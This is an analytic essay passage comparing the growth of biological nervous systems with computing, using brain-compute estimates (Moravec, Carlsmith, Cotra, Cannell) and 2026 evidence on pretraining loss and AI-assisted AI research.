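The longest fairly steady rise is in the relative brain size of primates. Hominin brain growth looks regular only when averaged over a million years or more. The best-supported changes of pace came with complex cells, with the denser forebrains of birds and mammals, and on the branch leading to humans. The last two happened within nerve tissue, so they involved no change of substrate.

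## Whether computing continues the biological curve

Genomes and brains grew at several different rates, and neither record continues beyond living animals. Drawing a single curve from early life to present machines requires a unit that applies to both organisms and computers. The usual choice is computation, the number of simple operations that a brain or a machine performs.

### Moravec's scale for brains and machines

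Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based his conversion rate between brains and computers on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand the retina unusually well, and robot vision programs do a similar job. He measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of computer instructions per second.

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports edges or movement in one patch of the image.
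2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a million detections take 100 million instructions.
3. The retina handles about ten images per second, which makes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it is worth about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The last step is the weakest because it scales from the retina to the brain by volume. The retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain, in his figures, has 100 billion. Scaling by number of neurons instead would make the brain only 1,000 times the retina, or one million MIPS, which is a hundredth of his estimate.

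The first of his two checks uses IBM's chess machine Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary chess program spends about 16,000 instructions on each position, so a general-purpose computer would need about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Deep Blue narrowly beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which fits his figure if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody has measured that fraction, and a different estimate for the brain would fit just as well with a different fraction.

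The other check compares memory with speed. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS, which is also the usual ratio in computers. The match depends on the one-byte figure, which is a guess.

The scale also rates a brain only by the smallest general-purpose computer that could imitate its behaviour, which gives a human a score of 100 million MIPS. Moravec estimates that a person carrying out general-purpose calculations, as a computer does, manages less than a millionth of a MIPS. By that measure, the earliest electronic computers were already far ahead of humans.

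### Carlsmith's wider range

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asks how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. These operations are arithmetic steps such as additions and multiplications. He wrote the report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts.

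The method he trusts most is to estimate how much computation it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second falls within the main range, although an instruction is not quite the same as a floating-point operation.

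Carlsmith gives less weight to Moravec's method of scaling up from one part of the brain, the retina. The retina differs from the rest of the brain, and it is unclear how much computation would be needed to fully reproduce even the retina. Some neural-network models of retinal cells suggest that it would take more than Moravec estimated.

The main range spans a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If computers double in speed every two years, this range alone makes the date at which they match the brain uncertain by about 27 years.

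By 2020, computers had reached the range. A graphics processor costing about $10,000 performed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer performed 4 × 10¹⁷. Yet no machine could do everything that a person can. Carlsmith stresses that a machine also needs enough memory, fast enough access to it and software that may be very hard to create. Computing speed is therefore a poor proxy for what a machine does, though it gives some indication of what the machine might be able to do with a good enough program.

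### Ten million times faster

In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000), the growth of the largest nervous systems is set beside the growth of memory in large computers.

| Animals | Neurons | Year | Bits of computer memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early worms, 570 million years ago | A few hundred | 1940 | A few hundred |
| Early fish, 470 million years ago | 100,000 | 1955 | 100,000 |
| Amphibians, 370 million years ago | A few million | 1965 | Millions |
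| Small mammals, 220 million years ago | Several hundred million | 1985 | 100 million |
| Early primates, after 65 million years ago | Several billion | 1995 | Several billion |
| Apes, 30 million years ago | 20 billion | 2000 | Tens of billions |

Moravec concluded that computers grew about as much in each decade as nervous systems had in every hundred million years, which is ten million times faster. A simpler calculation gives the same ratio. Going from 300 neurons to the human brain's 86 billion over 550 million years takes 28 doublings, or one every 20 million years. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, gives a doubling time of two years for computers from the 1950s to the 1970s.

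The ratio is fairly robust. Counting one neuron as one bit is arbitrary, but any other fixed rate would give the same doubling time. Ending with the African elephant, which has 257 billion neurons, instead of humans would add only about one and a half doublings.

The biological average includes a long period of little change. According to Moravec, the dinosaurs that lived alongside the first small mammals already had several billion neurons, and the largest brains changed only slowly until the dinosaurs died out more than 150 million years later. His numbers for extinct animals are rough guesses.

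Even so, computer memory has grown far faster than nervous systems did. Between 1940 and 2000, it grew by a factor of about 100 million. At their long-run pace, nervous systems would have grown by 0.0002% in those 60 years. No single exponential can describe both. On a semi-logarithmic chart, computer memory would form an almost vertical line at the end of the gentle slope for nervous systems.

Adding the growth of hominin brains and Hanson's growth modes could fill the gap between the biological trend and computing, but the resulting sequence switches from brain volume to world product and then to computer memory. It supports the idea that the fastest growth on Earth has become faster, which is a weaker claim than that one quantity has followed one curve. The doubling times of Hanson's modes fell from about 230,000 years under hunting to 15 years in the late twentieth century. Computers,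 with a doubling time of two years, grow only about eight times faster than that, a much smaller jump than Hanson's earlier ones.

Computers also gained many abilities in nearly the reverse of the order in which animals did. Animals could move and see hundreds of millions of years before humans could do long division. In his 1998 paper, Moravec compared advancing computers to a flood that covers arithmetic first, then chess and theorem proving, and only later movement, hand-eye coordination and social life. But he also saw robots as repeating animal evolution. He compared the light-seeking robots of about 1950 to bacteria, a robot cart that took five hours to cross 30 metres in 1980 to a slug, and his own mapping robots of 2000 to guppies.

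### A century of cheaper computing

Computing has a longer and steadier record than robotics. Moravec plotted how many MIPS $1,000 would buy, using 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. The table combines that chart with the doubling times he gives for later computers.

| Period | Main hardware | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1940 | Mechanical and electromechanical calculators | 1,000-fold, compared with calculation by hand | 4 years |
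| 1940–1980 | Vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits | 1,000,000-fold | 2 years |
| 1980s | Microprocessors | About 100-fold | 18 months |
| 1990s | Microprocessors | About 1,000-fold | 1 year |

Kurzweil's well-known version of this chart divides the century into five types of hardware: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In both charts, growth continued when one type replaced another. This is good evidence that the trend did not depend on any single device, and the pattern resembles the staggered logistic curves that Ge and colleagues describe.

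The shrinking doubling time was weaker evidence of lasting acceleration, because the one-year pace of the 1990s had not lasted. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) reported that ordinary computers had recently been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, which means doubling about every two years.

### The long stall and the recent surge

AI programs did not always get more computing power as computing became cheaper. From 1960 to 1990, computers became about 100,000 times as powerful, but Moravec found that the typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS, which he considered barely enough for an insect. He called this "the long stall".

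The computing power available to each AI program stayed roughly flat for years because budgets fell as fast as prices. AI researchers used machines costing $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 in the late 1980s. More research groups were also sharing the available money. Once the machines were about as cheap as a personal computer, budgets could hardly fall further, and the power per program began to double every year.

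Computer chess avoided the stall because companies lent their best machines to chess programs for publicity. Over four decades, the programs went from very weak play to beating the world champion. Moravec credits a handful of good ideas and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of positions the machines could examine. This supports his view that a lack of hardware held back the rest of AI. But chess is unusually well suited to fast search, so more hardware might have done less for vision or language in the same years.

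More recently, budgets have pushed in the other direction. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports estimates by the research group Epoch AI, based on data from 2020 to 2025 and companies' plans:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train leading models | 3.6-fold | 6.5 months |
| Efficiency of training methods | 3.0-fold | 7.6 months |
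| Both together ("effective compute") | 10.7-fold | 3.5 months |

Efficiency here means how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same performance. If hardware still improved at the pace Shulman and Bostrom reported, it would account for a factor of only 1.4 in the yearly growth of training computation. Larger budgets and longer training runs would account for the remaining factor of about 2.5, and budgets cannot grow faster than the economy indefinitely.

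The machine part of the curve therefore depends on what one measures. Computing per dollar rose throughout the stall, while the computing used for a typical AI program stayed flat for 30 years and later rose much faster than prices fell. Only computing per dollar looks like one long trend, and it is the weakest indicator of what AI systems could do.

### The computation behind evolution

Other comparisons count the total effort that went into producing an intelligent system. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system capable of transforming the world. One of her reference points, the "evolution anchor", is all the computation nervous systems performed from the first neurons to humans. Her median estimate for this anchor is about 10⁴¹ floating-point operations (FLOP).

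The calculation assumes that the average ancestor was a tiny animal with about as much brainpower as a nematode worm:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s each × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The last factor is a rounded figure for about a billion years. Seven billion people, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, perform 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, almost as much as the 10²⁵ FLOP/s of that entire ancestral population. Small animals account for most of the total because there were so many of them for so long.

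*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* suggests a revised upper bound of 1.79 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. The difference from the original estimate is small compared with the uncertainty in an earlier calculation by Shulman and Bostrom. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects with 100,000 neurons each, then multiplied by ten to account for other animals, giving 10²⁵ neurons. They estimated that simulating a billion years of this neural activity in one year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, depending on how detailed the model of each neuron needs to be, although their stated inputs put the lower end nearer 10³⁴.

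Engineers might need far less computation than evolution did. Evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, and much of it involved other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste could save 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good basis for choosing between these figures.

They also warn that the total could be too low because of observer selection. If intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, a rerun of evolution would probably fail unless it simulated a vast number of planets. The evolution anchor counts only the computation for one successful attempt and leaves out any failures elsewhere.

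How serious this is depends on an unsettled question about probability. Under the "self-sampling assumption", people should reason as if they were a random member of all observers. Every observer lives where intelligence evolved, so its evolution on Earth alone is no evidence of how likely that was. The "self-indication assumption" adds that people should favour theories on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolved easily, there would be far more observers, so under this assumption our existence would be strong evidence that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve.

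Shulman and Bostrom don't settle which is right. Under self-sampling, they look to intelligence that evolved separately, as in octopuses and crows. This evidence rules out some ways intelligence could be hard to evolve, but not the possibility that neurons were a lucky accident, because octopuses, crows and humans all inherited them from a common ancestor.

### The computation behind one lifetime

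Cotra also considered a "lifetime anchor", the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, it comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. The language model GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. That is about 30% of the lifetime anchor, but more than 17 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

Cotra doubted that a single lifetime was the right comparison. A newborn's brain may already contain useful structure from evolution, and models needed far more data than people do. GPT-3's training text would take about 100 human lifetimes to read. She therefore set the median for this anchor about 1,000 times higher than the lifetime total, before adjusting it further.

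Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, took lifetime computation more literally. He proposed that the ability of a well-designed brain or neural network depends mainly on one product:

training computation = operations per second × time spent learning

For a honeybee, he multiplied a billion synapses by 100 operations per second and by the million seconds it takes to mature, which gives 10¹⁷. His other estimates include:

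| System | Operations during learning |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10¹¹ |
| Honeybee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet (image recognition) | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Lizard | 10¹⁹ |
| AlphaGo (the board game Go) | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| VPT (the video game Minecraft) | 5 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human | 10²⁵ |

Within each group, systems with more training computation are generally more capable or versatile. This pattern is the best case for putting brains and machines on one scale, because training computation includes learning, which a comparison of raw speed leaves out. It also explains why faster hardware alone was not enough, because a network also needs a long training run.

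The two groups are much harder to compare with each other. Cannell judged VPT to be somewhere between a cat and a raven, but a critic rated it well below a cat because the real world is far more varied than a game. AlphaGo beats every human at Go but can do nothing else, so its place between a lizard and a cat reflects its training compute better than its intelligence.

Long-finned pilot whales are a problem for the formula even when it is applied only to animals, because they have more than twice as many cortical neurons as humans. Cannell replied that they mature faster and have less to learn from in the open ocean. That may be true, but it depends on the quality of experience, which the formula leaves out. His own list included the computers that once secured the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which performed about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, thousands of times his figure for a human, without learning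 anything.

The human figure is uncertain too. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s implies 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP over a billion seconds. If training computation grew 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3's level, the largest runs passed Cannell's figure for a human in about 2023. But METR's later results varied by type of work, so they do not show a single, general level of ability passing the human level.

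### Whether an operation means the same thing in both

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an imagined debate with Moravec and later forecasters, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects all such comparisons as a way to predict when human-level AI will arrive. His central objection is that "the resource gets consumed differently" in brains and machines. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI becomes possible once computers can draw 20 watts, and he sees no better reason to expect the two to need similar amounts of computation.

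One difference between brains and computers is speed. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things at once, while a chip can perform billions of steps a second, one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one by taking its operations in turn, but the reverse is often impossible. Yudkowsky infers that some tasks that take a brain a great deal of computation could take a computer very little.

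He also argues that the computation needed for human-level AI keeps falling as researchers learn more. A forecaster would have to know how fast that knowledge grows and how much computation each level of knowledge saves, but could not learn either from studying the brain.

Carlsmith's estimates partly withstand this objection because he offers them as evidence that certain amounts of computation would be enough with the right software, not that a machine needs as much as a brain does. A more efficient design would need less, so the estimates are more useful as rough upper limits than as predictions.

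Yudkowsky expected new methods to make the old calculations irrelevant. Alexander replies that progress since 2020 has come mostly from more computation, and that researchers can still express the gains from better methods as a multiple of computation. This record is good evidence that computation is a useful measure for comparing recent neural networks with each other.

It is weaker evidence when the machines compared work in very different ways. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could have matched AlphaGo with the methods of 2006 and only 8 to 16 times as much computation. If he is right, some improvements in method save far more computation than a steady multiplier would suggest, and brains differ from current networks at least as much as those older methods do.

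Moravec's comparison of growth rates avoids part of this problem, because the doubling times would stay the same if one operation in a brain were always worth a thousand in a computer. But the value of an operation changes. If efficiency triples each year, the same computation is worth about 700 times as much after six years, so a chart of raw operations leaves out a large part of the recent growth in what machines can do.

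## Whether the change from brains to computers causes the acceleration

By Moravec's comparison, computer memory grew about ten million times faster than nervous systems had, and the change of material is an obvious explanation. The argument has three steps:

1. Biological brains face limits on speed, size and energy, and on how they pass on what they have learned.
2. Electronic computers lack these limits or reach them much later.
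3. Intelligence therefore grows faster once it moves from brains to computers.

Even if computers have advantages over brains, it does not follow that moving to them causes the acceleration, because an advantage can raise the level of ability without changing its growth rate. Suppose a system's ability grows by 2% a year, and engineers move it to a material that makes it ten times as capable. After that jump, its ability still grows by 2% a year. The growth rate changes only if the new material keeps improving or shortens the time between improvements.

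### Speed, size and energy

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) contain the best-known lists of the advantages digital minds could have over brains. Both cover hardware, the ability to change one's own design, and easier cooperation between copies. The table compares some of these properties and adds two on which the brain may do better.

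| Property | Human brain | Electronic computer |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per second of one element | Up to about 200 | About 2 billion |
| Signal speed | Up to 120 metres per second | Up to 300 million metres per second |
| Limit on size | The skull, and the energy a body can spare | Money, power and cooling |
| Power | 20 watts | 700 watts for one H100, an AI chip from 2022 |
| Passing on a skill | Months or years of teaching | Minutes of copying |
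| Language needed for learning | Under 100 million words by age 13 | 15 trillion words and word pieces for the model Llama 3 |

Signal speed limits how large a brain can usefully be. Two parts of a system that must exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds can be at most 60 centimetres apart with nerve signals, or 1,500 kilometres apart with signals at the speed of light. A very large brain would have to think more slowly or let its parts work separately, while a computer can fill several buildings.

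Computers take ten million times as many steps per second as brains, but this matters less than it seems to because many language models produce words only tens of times faster than people. These models write 50 to 150 words or word pieces a second, while a person speaks two or three words a second. The brain makes up most of the difference because its neurons all work at once, and a model the size of GPT-3 needs about 350 billion operations for each word piece.

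Whether the brain or the chip is more energy-efficient depends on how much computation the brain performs. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the reduced precision common in AI, and Carlsmith thinks that rate is probably enough to match the brain. If the brain does perform that much computation, it is 35 times as efficient as the chip. At the top of Carlsmith's main range of estimates, the brain is 3,500 times as efficient, while at the bottom the chip is more efficient.

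The brain's energy advantage is clearer in learning. A brain that runs on 20 watts for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, uses 5.6 megawatt-hours. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, David Patterson and colleagues (2021) estimate that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours, about 230 times as much. But a trained GPT-3 can be copied, while every person has to learn from birth, so once about 230 copies are in use, the training energy per copy is no higher than for a person.

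### Copying and editing

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the most important difference between brains and computers is that what a computer learns can be copied. Digital computers of the same type all run a program the same way, so the connection strengths, or weights, that a network learns on one will work on any other. A brain's connection strengths suit only the neurons they developed with, so its knowledge dies with it. Hinton calls this kind of computation "mortal" in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). People can pass on part of what they know, but only by showing or telling others.

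Computers can copy what they have learned much faster than people can convey information by speech. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, or 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in about five minutes. Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, found that speech in 17 languages conveys about 39 bits per second. At that rate, the same transfer would take about 2,300 years. This comparison exaggerates the gap in useful knowledge, since much of what a network stores is redundant, but the gap would still be large after any reasonable correction.

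Copies can also learn together. A thousand copies of a network can each read different text and then average the changes to their weights, so every copy benefits from all the reading. This does affect the growth rate, because it shortens the time a system needs to learn from a given amount of experience.

Editing is a weaker advantage than Bostrom and Sotala expected. Programmers can change ordinary software line by line, but as Erden complains, they cannot break a neural network into parts they understand. They mostly improve networks by training them further or training new ones.

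Electronic hardware also does not guarantee exact copying. Hinton proposes electronic hardware that would be mortal too, because each device would learn to exploit the slight differences in its own components. It could use far less power, but nobody could copy its weights to another device. DNA, by contrast, is a digital code that cells have copied with very few errors for some four billion years, but animals cannot write what they learn into it. Computers were new in combining learning with exact copying, and that combination depends on digital design as much as on the material.

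### Design in place of natural selection

Natural selection tests a new variant by letting an organism live and reproduce, which takes about 25 years per generation in humans. It also can't transfer a useful organ from one branch of animals to another. Engineers can test many variants in a week, undo the failures and combine ideas from unrelated machines. They could do this before electronics, so design can speed up improvement without a move from brains to computers.

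The estimates Alexander reported for 2020 to 2025 allow a rough comparison of design and hardware. On a logarithmic scale, better hardware accounts for about 14% of the yearly growth in effective compute, larger budgets and longer training runs for 39%, and better methods for 47%.

This division understates the role of hardware, because some methods help only when a lot of computation is available. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a change to a network's design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ operations but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. Someone who measured only the large run would credit the whole gain to the design change, even though it would have helped very little on older machines.

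Much of the gain from better methods may come from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 on public text collections from each of those years, then compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, so the split could differ for leading models, which use at least a million times as many.

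### Culture and cooperation

People wrote most of the text in those collections, which suggests another rival explanation. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their abilities less to individual cleverness than to what they learn from one another. He calls a society that pools its knowledge this way a collective brain.

His best illustration is a calculation about two imaginary groups. A "Genius" works out a certain invention in one lifetime out of 10, and a "Butterfly" in only one out of 1,000. But each Genius has one friend to learn from and each Butterfly has ten. Anyone who has a friend with the invention picks it up from that friend half the time. If p is the share of the group that ends up with the invention, then:

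Geniuses: p = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5p

Butterflies: p = 0.001 + 0.999 × [1 − (1 − 0.5p)¹⁰]

About 18% of the Geniuses and 99.9% of the Butterflies end up with the invention. The Butterflies are a hundred times worse at inventing, yet far more of them have the invention, and both groups' brains are made of the same material.

Henrich also cites Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. He argues that its small population gradually lost complex skills such as making bone tools and fitted clothing. The archaeological evidence is disputed. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen and colleagues reject the general link between population size and technology that Henrich draws from such cases.

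In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that intelligence grows mainly through cooperation, when separate units join into larger ones. His examples range from the first complex cells to human societies, and he regards AI as another case. In one of his experiments, a computer started with many random 64-byte strings and repeatedly joined two of them, ran the result as a program and separated them again. Programs that could copy themselves often emerged and took over, even without random mutation.

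The experiment supports his view that complex behaviour can arise from combination, but its programs are far too simple to be evidence about human intelligence. The broader theory is hard to test, because one can describe nearly any advance as cooperation. Henrich's account makes a more specific prediction, that growth should speed up when more people can exchange more ideas. Electronics also helped people exchange ideas, through telephones and the Internet, while people still did the thinking.

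### Investment

Companies spend more on AI as it earns more. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in the part of 2026 he had data for. Growth sped up partly because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came to account for more of the total. Its revenue had been growing tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI.

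Revenue pays for more chips, so this feedback can accelerate progress even if neither the chips nor the methods improve any faster. But investment still depends partly on the material, because investors would be unlikely to pay for more computation if they couldn't expect better products from it.

### Speed-ups with and without a new material

If a new material for thought caused growth to speed up, the two should usually occur together in history.

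| Change | New material for thought? | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First nervous systems | Yes | Probably faster, though no single measure covers both sides |
| Farming | No | Much faster growth of the economy |
| Industry | No | Much faster growth of the economy |
| Electronic computers, 1960 to 1990 | Yes | Much cheaper computing, but little more of it for the typical AI program |
| Large neural networks, since 2012 | No | Rapid gains in AI |

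Farming and industry show that growth can speed up greatly while people do all the thinking with the same kind of brain. Moravec's "long stall" shows that a new material can be available for decades before AI benefits much from it. World economic growth was slower in the early twenty-first century than in the 1960s, even though computers had spread to nearly every office by then.

Nervous systems are the best historical case for the causal claim. They let an animal learn within its lifetime instead of waiting for natural selection. Hanson estimates that the largest brains then doubled in size about every 34 million years, while Sharov estimates that functional DNA doubled about every 340 million years. But brain size and DNA are different quantities, and nerve tissue introduced both a new material and a new way of improving. Computers did too, so neither case isolates the effect of the material.

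### Cause, condition or coincidence

The move from brains to computers could be related to the acceleration in three ways. It could be the cause, if moving information processing to electronics is enough to make intelligence grow faster. It could make faster growth possible, while other factors determine the timing and pace. Or it could be a coincidence, if growth would have sped up even without computers as the world became richer and more populous.

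The long stall is strong evidence that changing from brains to computers is not enough by itself to cause the acceleration. For the economic record, it is reasonable to call the link a coincidence, since farming and most of industrial growth came before computers. But coincidence is very unlikely for recent AI. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, which would take eight billion people about 1.2 million years if each did one operation per second without a break.

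AlexNet, the network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, illustrates an enabling condition. Its basic design dated from the 1980s, but it needed cheap enough hardware and enough data. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton describe training it on 1.2 million labelled images for five to six days, using two graphics cards made for video games. They expected better results simply from waiting for faster cards and larger image collections.

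An enabling condition can still affect the growth rate if it keeps improving. The cost of computing fell throughout the twentieth century, and no comparable process has made neurons cheaper. Without the fall in computing costs, larger budgets would have run out much sooner.

### A break in OpenAI's record

All leading AI systems in 2026 ran on electronic chips, as they had for years, so a new substrate cannot explain any change in their rate of progress that year. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of one such rate, that of progress in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict a large amount of text. Success in pretraining is usually measured as loss or, equivalently, as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each step. Lower values are better. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,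 regards the ability to predict text as the main source of a model's intelligence, which later training puts to use.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself went from falling about 2% a year to about 14% a year.

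The factor of seven depends heavily on how slow the earlier progress was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 differed little from GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. When the earlier trend is nearly flat, a small change in its slope changes the ratio a lot. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Mowshowitz also mentions Toby Ord's concern that the trend's shape may be a measurement artefact. He doubts this but notes that the sample of code was small.

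In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) proposed an explanation in which AI does none of the research. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In March 2026 it released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. On this account, a backlog of human ideas and unused computing power reached the models within a few months. The timing fits well, and a backlog would produce a sharp break even if research had continued at a steady pace. If this explanation is right, the fast decline should end once the backlog is used up, but a few months of data cannot test that.

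Loss also misses much of what makes models capable. After pretraining, they practise tasks and receive rewards for success in a stage called reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss leaves this stage out. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability.

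Techkoll reports that METR found no change in the trend of two capability indices when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use a longer written answer, including their reasoning, and that this skill can raise test scores while loss barely changes. The sevenfold figure therefore describes only one part of training at one company, and is too narrow to measure how fast machine intelligence is growing.

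### How much AI speeds up its own development

If AI systems do research on their successors, their speed and the ease of copying them can raise the growth rate itself, as the original argument requires. The best evidence on whether this has started comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw internal data and interviewed staff, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

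METR found that Anthropic's scores on an index of tasks with checkable answers had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Other ways of analysing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI and ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies.

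The attribution to AI is less certain than the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR overlooked the computing power that researchers use for experiments. He uses a model in which:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the useful labour and the company doubles its research compute to keep up, progress doubles. The extra labour multiplies progress by 1.46 and the extra compute by 1.37. Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration is below 50%. But the company would have bought some of that compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, so one could reasonably credit AI with part of the compute's contribution too.

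The timing suggests another explanation, large-scale reinforcement learning. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason step by step. Progress at Anthropic sped up similarly in late 2025. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup, so Anthropic's may also come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which it adopted a year later than OpenAI. On three of its four measures, Epoch AI likewise found that capabilities improved faster when reasoning models appeared. The fourth, a set of machine-learning problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed a steady trend.

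Measures of how much work AI does are more striking than measures of progress. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' productivity, based on an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's contributors merged per day. But METR found in its assessment that AI had not yet carried out major model-training work on its own. More code also does not speed up research by the same factor if experiments take as long as before.

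In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. An estimate of 1.9 is just below this threshold, but METR would not have been surprised by a true value of 1.3 or 3.

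By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements can be true if AI's help offset the growing difficulty of research and kept progress from slowing down. They could also reflect different definitions of progress.

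Companies with similar chips reported very different changes in speed. They all use the same material, but their methods, budgets and use of AI in research differ.

### The pace of effects outside the laboratory

Even if machine abilities grow faster, their effects on the world may not grow as fast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will determine how soon AI changes society. They also see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended tasks.

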